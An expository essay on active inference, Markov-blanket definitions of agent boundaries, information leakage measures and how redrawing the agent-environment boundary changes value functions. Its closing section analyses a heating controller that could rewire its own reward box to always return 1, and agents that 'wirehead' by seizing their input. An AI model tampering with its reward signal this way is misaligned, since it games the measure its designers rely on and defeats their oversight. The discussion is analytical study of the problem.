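The matching agent violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. It prefers guaranteed warmth to guaranteed cold, but this preference reverses when each option is given a 10% chance and combined with a 90% chance of warmth. The first mixture is still guaranteed warmth, while the second is the heater that fails one time in ten, which the agent prefers. So the agent's ranking of the four heaters cannot be a ranking by expected utility, whatever utilities are assigned to warm and cold.

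The choice looks less strange once ambiguity is included. The entropy of the outcomes is the sum of the ambiguity and the mutual information between outcomes and hidden states. Substituting this into the formula for G gives

G(π) = −(expected log-preference) − I(o; h).

The agent therefore maximises expected log-preference plus the information it expects to gain. With the unreliable heater, it expects to gain 0.325 nats by learning whether the room is warm. If the heater always works but the thermometer wrongly reads cold one time in ten, the thermometer still has a 90% chance of reading warm, but its readings carry no information about the room. G is then 0.325, so the agent prefers a reliable heater with a reliable thermometer, for which G is 0.105. Expected information gain lowers G even if the agent has no use for the information, so the formula is better suited to exploration than to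 heating a room.

Millidge and colleagues think that the divergence objective may also explain probability matching. When one option wins 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the worse one about 10% of the time, although always choosing the better one would win more. The explanation works if the preferred distribution covers the choices themselves, with 0.9 on the better option. If it covers wins and losses instead, someone who prefers to win 90% of the time should always choose the better option, because matching wins only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time.

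Matching and maximising agree when all policies have outcomes of equal entropy (or, once ambiguity is included, offer equal information), because the two scores then differ by the same amount for every policy. They also agree when C is sharply peaked. Da Costa and colleagues build C from a reward R by making C(h) proportional to exp(βR(h)), where β sets how strongly the agent prefers high rewards. In the limit of infinite β, the policy with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward, and entropy only breaks ties. For the heaters, the two objectives agree well before that limit, since the matching agent switches to the reliable heater once its preference for warm passes about 0.963.

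Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to maximise reward only one step ahead, even in the limit. It scores an action by all the ways the agent could continue, including those the agent would later reject. A newer version, sophisticated inference, uses only the continuations the agent would choose, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

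An expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between warm and cold if they have equal utility. But if C, the agent's preferred distribution over outcomes, gives them equal probability, an agent that tries to match C wants each half the time, so guaranteed warmth has a risk of ln 2, or about 0.693. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) therefore represents a lack of preference about a variable by setting its preferred distribution equal to the one the agent predicts, which makes the risk zero.

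### What the modeller writes and what the system does

In many working models, C is an input. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) gives its agent a list of preferences over future outcomes. *Normative active inference* (2025), which applies the theory to AI governance, also supplies C to the model. C is then an assumption about what the agent wants, which may be wrong.

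Work on the free energy principle also uses "prior preferences" in another sense. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), the phrase refers to the distribution over external paths that characterises a system's behaviour. Friston and colleagues write that a system at steady state will "look as if" it is minimising risk. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, a system's highly probable states attract it, so one may describe them as the states it values.

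On the steady-state reading, an agent's preferred distribution is by definition its typical one, so in the long run the risk is zero, and no agent can have a goal that it consistently fails to reach. On this reading, a person who bites their nails on nine days out of ten, despite trying to stop for years, prefers to bite them with probability 0.9. Likewise, a heating controller set to 21 degrees with a boiler that never gets past 18 would prefer 18, and the unheated house from the previous section would prefer to be cold in winter.

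If "look as if" was never meant to claim more than this, as a defender can fairly reply, then the preference only redescribes what the system does. It can't explain the behaviour or show that things are going badly for the system.

A better criterion is whether the system finds another route when something blocks the usual one. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* starts from a definition of intelligence attributed to William James, "a fixed goal with variable means of achieving it". The house has only one way of getting cold. The nail-biter may put on gloves to stop biting and then take them off to bite, which suggests two conflicting goals that the figure of nine days in ten doesn't reveal.

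Some proponents of active inference accept that habits can become goals. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) hold that a prediction works as a goal when it has high precision, which roughly means that the agent is very confident in it. Some bodily predictions are precise from birth, other predictions become precise through repetition, and people adopt still other predictions from parents and peers.

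Learning preferences by repetition alone would be risky. Suppose an agent's C starts out as if it came from ten past readings, nine of them warm, and each new reading adds one to the count. If the boiler breaks and the next 90 readings are cold, the preference for warm falls to 9/100, and the agent now prefers cold. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* avoids this for basic needs by fixing some preferences, such as a body temperature of around 37 degrees, so that experience cannot change them.

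*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated agent with three fixed needs, which it has to meet from the resources around it to "survive". The agent infers which need matters most at the moment, given the state of the others and the opportunities nearby, and then chooses a policy to meet it. Similarly, a lecturer may not notice a full bladder until the lecture ends. Solms and colleagues argue that needs can't simply be added up, because an animal that is overheating and suffocating will die if it deals only with the heat. The agent still compares policies by a single number, expected free energy, but calculates it from a model that keeps the needs separate.

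The paper is mainly about whether such an agent could have feelings, but its claim about behaviour is easier to assess. It claims that the agent can show "hedonic place preference", as animals do when they are drawn to cocaine or morphine even though the drugs have no nutritional value. If the agent keeps returning to such a place, then being there is one of its preferences under the steady-state reading, even though the designers' list contains only the three needs.

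### The dark room

If organisms act to keep surprisal low, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it will surprise them. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is a debate about this problem between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

Friston's answer to the dark-room problem is that surprise depends on the agent's model. The sensations in a dark room have zero entropy because they never vary. But if the agent's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01, every moment in the room has a surprisal of 4.61 nats, so the agent leaves. An agent whose species evolved to live in caves would stay, because its model gives darkness a high probability.

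Thornton objects that this makes the theory fit almost anything. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium, all of which minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. Each has a pink blob in the corner of its image. The first crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view, and the second does nothing. The third wanders off and finds a tartan flag, whose pattern suits its model. The fourth recognises a pink elephant and flees.

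Friston replies that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution will favour it. Clark doubts this, since many animals share a wood and each is adapted to it in its own way. Friston accepts that minimising surprise is a tautology, and he thinks the same of survival of the fittest, but he says the free energy principle explains how organisms minimise surprise. His reply explains why an agent with a particular model leaves the room. It doesn't predict which model the agent will have, so the explanation still depends on the preferences built into the model.

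Sun and Firestone (2020) revive the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argue that hunger alone doesn't explain why a person would leave a dark room, because someone lying there can predict quite accurately that they will get hungrier and then die. If the explanation is that people predict they won't linger in dark rooms, then any behaviour can be explained the same way, such as dancing by a prediction that one won't stay still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. Sun and Firestone compare this with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty.

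Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, answer that agents have to minimise free energy over the long run, and that actions that provide information lower expected free energy. There is little to learn in a dark room, so a curious agent goes outside, even if that means more surprise for a while. This answer is better because it yields testable predictions, for example about eye movements. But once an agent has learned all it can about a stable world, it gains no more information outside than inside, and only its preferences, C, keep it out of the room. Seth and colleagues also concede that their account may not explain the details of riding rollercoasters or reading poetry, and they describe the free energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses, not as a hypothesis itself.

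### Belief and desire

Decision theory explains why someone drinks a glass of water by a belief (that water relieves thirst) and a desire (to relieve it). Some versions of active inference replace both with a prediction that one is drinking. Sun and Firestone point out that a person can remove the mismatch between this prediction and their dry mouth either by drinking or by dropping the prediction. Dropping it is often easier, so the theory has to explain why anyone drinks. Treating such predictions as unrevisable would explain this, but it would also wrongly imply that nobody can go on hunger strike. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that goals have no fixed hierarchy, which allows a political cause to outweigh the prediction of eating.

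The complaint is weaker against expected free energy, which uses one distribution for what the agent expects and another for what it prefers. Millidge and colleagues say that Bayesian inference contains no goals by itself, and they add them through a separate "desire distribution".

Even so, writing preferences as probabilities has the drawback that their scale affects the agent's choices. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the same way if all its utilities are doubled. But if we double the log-preferences of the matching agent, and rescale so that the probabilities still add up to 1, its preference for warm rises from 0.9 to 0.81/0.82, or 0.988. That is above 0.963, so the agent switches from the unreliable heater to the reliable one. Knowing only how an agent ranks gambles under expected utility is therefore not enough to determine C.

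### Critch's objections

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch describes a structure much like a Friston blanket but rejects the idea that organisms minimise free energy, for three reasons.

He thinks many organisms are better described as satisficers, which settle for an option that is good enough, than as optimisers. Active inference can partly capture this, because many versions give each policy a probability proportional to exp(−G). Among the four heaters, the one that fails one time in ten would then get 38% and the one that always works 35%. But such an agent still compares scores, whereas a satisficer could stop looking after the first acceptable heater.

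Critch also says that the assumption of energy minimisation overlooks collective bargaining, through which organisms can save energy and use it for other, possibly idiosyncratic goals. As worded, this seems to confuse metabolic energy with the theory's free energy, which is a quantity from information theory, as Friston, Thornton and Clark stress. An animal can minimise free energy while burning many calories. The point about other goals still holds, because explaining what keeps organisms alive doesn't explain what they will do with surplus energy.

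Critch's last and most serious objection is that organisms are more likely to exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers than because they minimise surprise. Suppose an animal is permanently sedated while machines hold its temperature, oxygen and blood sugar at the values its body expects. Its bodily preferences are satisfied, but it no longer makes decisions, so by Critch's standard something essential has failed. A proponent could add "making decisions" to the preferred outcomes in C, which can accommodate almost anything, but the addition would come from Critch's account of what organisms preserve and not from the free energy principle.

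## Can a boundary be measured by the information that leaks across it?

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch describes organisms using a Markov blanket that can leak, and he measures the leaks in each direction separately. He defines a living system by four conditions. It is part of the world. It has a boundary that approximately separates its interior, which he calls the viscera, from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward. Finally, the boundary and the viscera together make decisions that keep all four conditions true. Cell membranes, fences and national borders can all be boundaries in this sense. Critch avoids the word "agent" because living systems often aren't very agentic, even when they meaningfully have preferences.

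### The missing arrows

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one. Each state W includes every detail of the world. A transition function T gives the probability of each next state, and T and a starting distribution together give a probability distribution φ over whole histories.

Each state then splits into four parts: the viscera V, the active boundary A, the passive boundary P and the environment E. The split is a factorisation, so the four parts together determine W without redundancy, but they need not occupy separate regions of space. For the heating controller, V is the memory, A is the position of the switch, P is the sensor's reading, and E is the room, the weather and the rest of the world.

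Each part could influence each part of the next state, which makes sixteen possible arrows. A perfect directed boundary lacks four of them.

| From this step | To V′ | To A′ | To P′ | To E′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | yes | yes | **no** | **no** |
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| P | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| E | **no** | **no** | yes | yes |

(A prime marks the next time step.) The room and the controller's memory can change each other only through the boundary. The room normally does so through the reading, and the memory through the switch.

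### Infiltration and exfiltration

In real systems, these four arrows are usually faint but not absent. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a plain-language account of Critch's definition, gives the examples of viruses in the air, which affect a person in ways that the person can't control, and brain waves, which spread into the surroundings. Critch measures such leaks by conditional mutual information:

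- infiltration = Agg over t of I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P)
- exfiltration = Agg over t of I((P′, E′); V | A, P, E)

Infiltration is what the environment reveals about the system's next interior and action to someone who already knows its present interior and boundary. Exfiltration is the same thing in the other direction, so mind-reading would be an example. (A leak can be welcome or unwelcome, which matters for norms of respect between agents.)

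For a simple case, suppose the environment is a fair coin that lands afresh at every step, and the boundary never changes. With probability q, the next state of the viscera copies the coin directly. Otherwise it is a fresh fair coin of its own. V′ then matches E with probability (1 + q)/2, and the leak is

1 − h((1 + q)/2), where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

| Chance of copying, q | Chance that V′ matches E | Leak in bits |
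|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The leak grows slowly at first as a system copies its environment more often. Copying one time in ten leaks less than a hundredth of a bit, so a limit that looks strict in bits can permit a good deal of direct influence.

"Agg" stands for a way of combining the leaks from each step, which Critch leaves open. It could be the average, an average that discounts later steps, or the maximum. If a membrane tears for one step in a hundred and lets through one bit, the average leak is 0.01 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. The maximum seems better for an organism that a single breach could kill.

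Because infiltration takes the present interior as known, it also avoids the problem of the unheated house, where warmth left over from a hot afternoon broke the blanket formed by the wall. That warmth is already part of V, so infiltration counts only what the environment adds at each step.

Even with zero leakage in both directions, the inside and outside can be dependent given the boundary. If one fresh coin toss sets both V′ and E′ at every step, the viscera and the environment always match, but both measures are zero because no earlier state predicts the toss. Critch's causal diagram excludes such a common cause, but his two measures can't be used to detect one.

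The length of the time step can determine whether there is a leak at all, although Critch, who suggests that a later version could include it, doesn't think this is crucial. Suppose a light shining into a person's eye is on or off at random at each step. The eye copies the light at each step, and the brain copies the eye one step later. Infiltration is zero, because the eye's present state determines the brain's next one. If the modeller records only every second step, the brain's next recorded state is a copy of the light's present state, while the eye's present state shows only the light's previous one. Infiltration is now 1 bit, even though all the information still passes through the eye.

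### Searching for tight boundaries

A search for boundaries needs some criterion besides minimal leakage. If a modeller puts the whole world in the viscera and gives the environment only one possible state, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero, so a search that only minimised leakage could return a boundary around the whole universe.

*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025) describes a milder version of the problem in practice. Its algorithm searches unlabelled simulation records for agents. It groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group has a Markov blanket, allowing a small leak ε. If any group fails, it tries again with fewer groups. Finally, it sorts each group's variables into sensory, active and internal ones.

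The simulated agents were simple controllers in a shared environment. When they interacted or shared resources, the algorithm quickly merged them into one agent. This may be partly because its first step groups variables by all the information they share, including information that passes through the proper channels, which Critch's measures would not count as a leak. The algorithm also treated identically behaving agents as one, such as solar panels that all respond to the sun in the same way. It tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed, so the method worked only if the simulated agents avoided rare changes.

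Critch's construction also needs a rule for sorting the boundary into active and passive parts, and the sorting affects the measured leak. If a sensor copies the environment, the copying counts as perception if the modeller puts the sensor in the passive part, P, but as infiltration if the modeller puts it in the active part, A. Critch assigns each feature to whichever side mostly controls it. In a comment on the post, Garrabrant objected that both sides seem to control some features and neither seems to control others.

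Critch replied by using the Shapley value, which divides credit among contributors by averaging what each adds over every order they could join in. Suppose a feature of the boundary carries one bit of information. The viscera alone would reveal 0.2 bits of it, the environment alone 0.5, and both together all of it. The viscera add 0.2 bits if they come first and 0.5 if they come second, so their share is 0.35. The environment has the larger share, 0.65, so the feature is passive.

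But suppose there is one fair coin in the viscera and another in the environment, and the feature is 1 exactly when they differ. Neither coin alone gives any information about the feature, though together they determine it, so the shares are equal and give no reason to assign the feature to the active part rather than the passive part. Garrabrant's alternative handles this case better because it would let the two parts overlap. The active part would be the smallest part of the boundary that contains all the information flowing from the viscera, and the passive part would be the smallest that contains all the information flowing from the environment.

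### A rule that keeps itself true

Critch models a system's decision-making as a decision rule r, a function that takes (V, A, P) and returns a probability distribution over (V′, A′). The controller's rule could be to record the latest reading and switch on the heat if the reading is below 20. The true transition function also depends on E, so any such rule is likely to be slightly wrong.

The description error measures how far the rule's predictions are from the system's true behaviour. It can be defined as the average KL divergence of the true behaviour from the predicted behaviour, or as the average Wasserstein distance between the two. The Wasserstein distance is roughly how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, and it suits states with a natural distance between them, such as temperatures.

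With the KL version, the error at each step has two parts:

average error of r = I((V′, A′); E | V, A, P) + average D(p(V′, A′ | V, A, P) ‖ r(V, A, P)).

The first part is the leak at that step, and the second is how far the rule departs from the best prediction that ignores the environment. In the coin example with q = 0.5, the best rule treats V′ as a fair coin and has an error of 0.19 bits, all of it leakage. A rule that predicts heads nine times in ten has an error of 0.93 bits, of which 0.74 comes from its departure from the best rule. Neither part can be negative, so if a rule describes the system perfectly at every step, infiltration is zero. Critch states this as a corollary, and it holds for any suitable measure of error, because if V, A and P fully determine the probabilities of V′ and A′, also knowing the environment doesn't improve the prediction.

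The corresponding rule for the environment is the situation rule, which takes (A, P, E) and returns a distribution over (P′, E′). It can be accurate only if exfiltration is low.

The last of Critch's four conditions is deliberately circular. A rule fits well over an interval if its description error, aggregated over that interval, is small. This requires the boundary to remain mostly intact and the system to avoid actions that stop the rule from describing it. A mouse's rule may predict its movements well for a year, but if the mouse then eats poison, the rule continues to predict movements that no longer happen, and the error rises. For the fit to last, the mouse has to make choices that leave it able to keep choosing by the same rule, and the environment has to remain hospitable. Critch justifies the condition by selection, because systems that decide in self-preserving ways tend to last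 longer, so the world contains more of them.

A lasting fit doesn't prove that the system's decisions caused it to last. The rule "stay as you are" describes a rock well for centuries, and little infiltrates the rock except through its surface. To tell the rock from the mouse, an observer would have to know what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. The mouse would have died if it had ignored the cat, but the rock couldn't have behaved differently.

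Pacific salmon pose a different difficulty because they swim upstream, spawn and die. Critch's definition can fit a salmon well until the rule it follows leads to its death, but the salmon's most important decisions don't perpetuate that rule. Self-preservation is therefore at best part of what a salmon's behaviour is for.

### What the rule leaves open

A decision rule need not maximise anything. Critch's examples include a rule that updates beliefs by Bayes' theorem and then picks at random among actions with nearly the highest expected utility, and a satisficing rule, which he considers more realistic. A controller that decides by tossing a coin also has a perfectly accurate decision rule, provided the coin is inside it. Critch stresses that a low description error means the rule predicts the system well, not that the system decides well.

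Many rules can fit the same system. An observer who allows an error of 0.05 bits accepts every rule within that limit. Even a limit of zero doesn't always single out one rule, because situations that never arise don't affect the average error. If the controller has never had a reading above 30 degrees, a rule that switches on the heat at 35 fits as well as one that doesn't.

The inputs to the rule also don't restrict what the system values, since the rule could include a calculation of expected utility over states of the room. If stickers are unavailable, the controller that values a reading of 20 and the one that values a room at 20 degrees switch on the heat under the same conditions, so one decision rule describes them both. Once stickers are available, their rules differ because they value different things, but an observer still has to infer those values from their behaviour.

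*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* proposes to infer a system's goals by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function that explains the system's actions. Many reward functions could explain the same actions, so the proposal favours simpler ones, on the grounds that most environments select for simple policies. So far, the implementation finds boundaries but does not infer goals.

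### Following a grasshopper

Demski objects that a Markov blanket cannot follow an agent that moves unpredictably. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, an imaginary dialogue that another researcher wrote and Demski commented on, illustrates this with a grasshopper. In the example, the model's variables are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular times. The grasshopper is on the middle of three patches of ground and will jump left or right depending on what it senses.

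The modeller has to choose which variables belong to the grasshopper before knowing which way it jumps. If the set includes both the left and the right patch at the next step, one of them will contain only air. If it includes neither, it leaves out the grasshopper. No fixed set contains all of the grasshopper and nothing else whichever way it jumps. Demski thought Cartesian frames and active inference didn't solve this either, but he saw no fundamental reason why some other mathematical structure couldn't.

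A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* accepts the objection for blankets that consist of nodes in a causal graph, but not for blankets in general. Conditional independence applies to any variables, and a variable can be any function of the world's state. "The temperature of the grasshopper's skin" is such a variable, and it refers to different regions as the grasshopper moves. Critch's construction permits this, since V, A, P and E are functions of W. The modeller can describe the field by its position relative to the grasshopper, so that a jump to the left shifts the field one patch to the right. The jump then changes the environment, but the grasshopper's variables still describe the grasshopper. Demski has accepted much of this argument, and the title of his essay on the objection now includes the exception "Unless they're non-causal".

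The exception makes interventions harder to define. In a graph of physical regions, the arrows show which regions affect which, and it is fairly clear what it means to intervene on a region. It is less clear what it means to intervene on the temperature of the grasshopper's skin. An experimenter could warm the skin, move the grasshopper into the sun or replace it with a warmer grasshopper, and each would have different later effects. Critch still needs causal directions to distinguish perception from action. One possible repair is to accept a high-level variable only if all the physical ways of setting it to a given value have the same consequences for the other high-level variables. This requirement would be hard to meet for an animal.

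The modeller also needs a function that finds the grasshopper in any possible state of the world. Writing this function requires knowing what counts as a grasshopper, though not where the grasshopper is now. The modeller can then use the blanket to test whether the grasshopper is well separated from its surroundings, but hasn't used it to discover the grasshopper.

Other proposals build movement into the basic definitions. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (2017) identifies objects with patterns of values instead of sets of variables. Three patches at two times, each occupied or empty, give six variables and 2⁶ = 64 sets of variables. A pattern can specify each variable as occupied or empty, or leave it unspecified, so there are 3⁶ = 729 patterns. "Middle, then left" and "middle, then right" are different patterns, and either can occur without the other.

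*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls the grasshopper's kind of change counterfactual variation in extent, because objects in different possible histories occupy different variables. If only the values of the variables differed, the variation would be in value. The thesis applies the same distinction to actions, so a jump is an action in extent and changing colour on the spot is an action in value. This answers Demski's objection directly, although the definitions of action and perception in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* take as given which patterns count as entities.

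The relabelling algorithm in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* can also follow a moving object, such as a travelling wave. The probability that a label changes depends only on the blanket's large-scale variables. A grasshopper's decision to jump would therefore have to affect these variables before it could move the grasshopper's boundary.

### Leaks that observation misses

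Infiltration is supposed to measure causal separation, but it is a conditional mutual information, a statistical quantity that can overstate or understate causal influence. Suppose V and E are independent fair coins, and V′ is 1 exactly when they differ. Infiltration is then 1 bit, since someone who knows V can work out V′ from E. But E alone reveals nothing about V′, and someone who knew E first could equally well credit the whole bit to V.

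James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, use this example to argue that transfer entropy should not be called a flow, though they accept it as a measure of how much one series helps predict another. Transfer entropy is widely used and, like infiltration, is a conditional mutual information between one thing's past and another's present. Conditioning on V removes the information that V and E both supply, but it also adds any that they supply only together, as a coded message and its key do. By the same reasoning, infiltration measures how much the system's next state depends on the environment, not how many bits pass through the boundary.

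A similar example shows how a leak can go unnoticed. If V′ is 1 exactly when two features of the environment differ, the leak of 1 bit appears only when both features are measured together. Critch avoids this by including every detail of the world in W, though no actual observer records them all.

A more serious problem is that infiltration can be zero despite a leak, if the boundary already contains the leaked information. Suppose the room is warm or cold at random at each step, and the controller has a perfectly accurate sensor. The controller ignores the sensor and instead uses a hidden wire that carries the room's state directly into its memory. This wire is an arrow from E to V′, which a directed boundary should not have. But infiltration is zero, because the sensor reading already determines the room's state. With the same wire, infiltration is 0.08 bits if the sensor is wrong one time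 in a hundred, and 0.47 bits if it is wrong one time in ten.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) describe the general problem in *Quantifying causal influences*. If X is a copy of Z, the mutual information between X and Y given Z is zero, even if X strongly influences Y. This affects which goals the controller can pursue. A sticker on the sensor would fool a controller that relied on the reading, but not one with the wire. An observer who took the zero to mean no influence would predict that the sticker would fool both.

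An experimenter could detect the wire by setting the reading at random, regardless of the temperature, and checking whether the memory still follows the room. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) describes a measure of this kind that Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani developed. They calculate the information flow from one variable to another from the effects of imposing values on the variables involved, and for the wire it is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues think this measure also has faults and propose corrupting the arrow itself. Feeding the wire random temperatures while leaving the sensor alone would change the joint distribution of room, reading and memory by a KL divergence of 1 bit, and they define the arrow's strength as that divergence.

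The measured leak also depends on φ, the distribution over histories. Suppose the viscera always copy the environment, but the environment's coin now lands heads only once in a thousand tosses. The leak falls from 1 bit to 0.011 bits. If the coin never lands heads, the leak is zero, even though the viscera would still copy heads if it came up. In a world that varies little enough, almost any division of variables would pass as a boundary.

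One could reply that φ should be the true distribution over the world's histories, which includes every disturbance nature will ever produce. If those disturbances are varied enough, they serve the same purpose as an experimenter's interventions. However, nobody knows the true φ, and in a simulation the modeller chooses the starting conditions and so partly determines the result.

Channel capacity would remove some of this dependence. It is the largest mutual information that any distribution of inputs could produce, and Janzing and colleagues say it measures potential rather than actual influence. In the coin example, a fair coin produces the largest leak, so the capacity is 0.19 bits at q = 0.5 and 1 bit at q = 1, however rarely heads comes up. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information for measuring causal strength because capacity can depend on inputs that rarely or never occur,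 which makes it hard to estimate from data. Including such inputs seems desirable for a boundary, since a membrane should count as weak if it would fail under a poison that the cell has not yet met. But no record of the cell's past shows how it would respond to that poison, so someone would have to expose the cell to it or know enough about the membrane to predict the result.

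## What changes when the boundary is redrawn?

Programs that learn to play Atari games usually shrink each screen image before processing it further. A modeller can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large ones. The program runs the same way under either description, but *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) points out that the two descriptions generally have different optimal value functions.

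An optimal value function gives the highest total reward an agent can expect after taking a given action in a given state. Two large images that shrink to the same small one may have different values if the agent receives the large images, but they become a single state with a single value if it receives only the small one.

### One learner, two guarantees

Jiang's smallest example is a contextual bandit, a task in which the agent sees a context, takes one action and receives a reward, with no later consequences. The two contexts, A and B, are equally likely. The only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner picks the candidate function that best predicts the rewards, but it has only one candidate, which predicts 0.5 in both contexts. The learner therefore has nothing to learn or decide, and it earns 0.5 on average.

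Suppose a pre-processing step erases the difference between A and B. If the step belongs to the agent, the environment has two states, with true values of 1 and 0. If the step belongs to the environment, the agent receives one state, whose true value is 0.5 because the reward is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest.

A standard theorem guarantees that the learner's average reward is at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

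Here v* is the average reward of the best policy, C measures how well the data cover the available actions and is 1 in this case, and ε is the error from limited data, which we assume is 0. The last term, ε_approx, is the mean squared difference between the true values and the predictions of the best candidate function.

| | Pre-processing inside the agent | Pre-processing in the environment |
|---|---|---|
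| True values | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| Mean squared error of the constant 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed average reward | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average reward received | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A guarantee of −0.5 is useless because the rewards are never negative. Jiang repairs the theorem by weakening its requirement on a candidate function. The function now has to match the average reward over the situations that the learner's possible policies lead to, rather than the true value of every state. It must also satisfy a condition on squared errors so that the algorithm can find it. The constant 0.5 meets these conditions wherever the boundary is drawn, and the new guarantee is 0.5 in both columns.

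The best attainable reward, v*, is also 0.5 in both columns, but only because there is one action. When the agent has a choice, v* can change too. In a game adapted from one of Jiang's constructions, a player chooses one of two tables and looks for a coin under the left or right cup. At the first table the coin is under the left cup 90% of the time, and at the second it is equally likely to be under either. If the coin's position is part of the state the player receives, the player can find it every time at either table. If the position is hidden, the best policy is to sit at the first table and lift the left cup, where the coin is 90% of the time.

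In both versions the player wants only the coin. But only the player who can't see the coin has a reason to prefer the first table, and someone watching the player who can see it would learn nothing about where to sit. Jiang describes a practical case in which researchers trained networks to imitate a planner that restarts a simulated game from a copy of the computer's memory. If the copy includes the random-number generator, the planner can predict how every chance event will turn out, whereas the network gets only the screen as input.

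The average reward of a fixed policy from the start of the task doesn't depend on the boundary. For example, the policy "first table, left cup" finds the coin 90% of the time whatever the modeller counts as the agent.

Jiang proves that collecting data can fail to reveal the right boundary. In a task with so many contexts that each appears at most once in the data, about half the rewards might be 1 and the rest 0. Every reward could be a coin toss, in which case 0.5 is the true value of every context, or each context could always give the same reward, in which case 0.5 is wrong for all of them. The data would look the same either way. An experimenter could settle the question by returning to one context several times, but what counts as the same context depends on the boundary. For example, an experimenter can reset a game by restoring the computer's whole memory or by replaying the same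 screens and button presses, but the two methods reset different states.

### Moving a choice across the boundary

Jiang moves a processing step from one side of the boundary to the other, while Garrabrant's operations on Cartesian frames move a choice. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the ability to switch between ways of dividing up the world as one reason to use frames.

To externalise part of the agent's choice, the modeller first sorts the agent's options A into a set of groups, B. The environment now chooses the group b, along with its original option e. The agent chooses a function q that picks one option from every group. The resulting world is

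q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b) · e.

Suppose a person has four options because they decide both whether to take an umbrella and whether to wear a coat. The modeller groups these options by umbrella and externalises the group, as if a friend had decided whether to pack the umbrella. The person now has four different options: always wear the coat, never wear it, wear it only with an umbrella, or wear it only without one. The environment also has four options, since it now determines both the umbrella and the weather.

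In the original frame, the person controls whether they have an umbrella, but in the new frame they observe it. As with any observable property, a preference about it no longer affects their choices, provided the chance of having an umbrella is the same whichever option they choose. A strong liking for umbrellas could make the person take one in the first frame, but it doesn't change how they dress in the second.

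Externalising doesn't make everything outside the agent observable. If the modeller tries to externalise the weather, all of the person's options fall into one group, because the person's choice doesn't affect the weather. The frame stays the same, so a person who couldn't see the rain before still can't see it.

Internalising works in the other direction. The modeller sorts the environment's options into groups and lets the agent choose the group. In the earlier frame with one umbrella and two kinds of weather, internalising the weather gives the agent four options and the environment one. With the same utilities, the agent chooses sun and no umbrella, which is worth 10. If we add c to the utility of both rainy worlds, the agent switches to rain with an umbrella, worth 6 + c, once c is more than 4. A liking for rain, which no choice in the original frame could reveal, can now change the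 agent's choice.

In the new frame, the "agent" is the person and the weather together, but the person has no more control over the weather than before. A modeller who forgets this will take a wet afternoon as evidence that somebody wanted rain. Redrawing the boundary changes which comparisons between worlds the agent gets to make, but not the utility function or the set of possible worlds.

### Where the reward is computed

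In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the environment produces the rewards, so a robot's reward circuit counts as outside the agent even if it is inside the robot. Moving the circuit inside the agent might seem to give the agent a more secure goal.

Suppose the heating controller has a reward box, which returns 1 when the sensor reads 20 and 0 otherwise. Heating the room earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9. The controller can also leave the room cold and rewire the box so that it always returns 1. Rewiring is an ordinary action if the box is in the environment, and self-modification if the box is part of the agent. A controller that maximises the box's future output will rewire it, because that raises the expected reward from 0.9 to 1. A controller that judges the future by the box's present rule will leave it alone, because a cold room with a rewired box gives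 no readings of 20. Whether the controller rewires the box therefore depends on whether its utility function ranks the box's outputs or the sensor's readings, and not on which side of the boundary the box is on.

Moving the box inside the agent can still hide the problem. If the modeller treats the box as fixed, the agent's list of actions no longer includes rewiring it, even if the real controller could still do so. Being inside a body also does little to protect the box. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, Luke Muehlhauser compares theoretical agents that seize their own input with rats that "wirehead" when scientists give them direct control of the input to their reward circuitry, which is inside their skulls.

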